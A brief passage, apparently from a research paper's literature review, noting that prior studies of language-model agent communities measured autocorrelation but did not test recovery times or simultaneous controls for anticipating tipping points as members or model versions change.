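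Those populations had fixed members and fixed models, and the test did not track recovery as the populations approached a tipping point. Zhang and colleagues compared AC1 between communities of agents with different values, but did not disturb a community and time its recovery. No work published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have used simultaneous controls or recovery times to anticipate a tipping point in language-model agents while members or model versions were changing.
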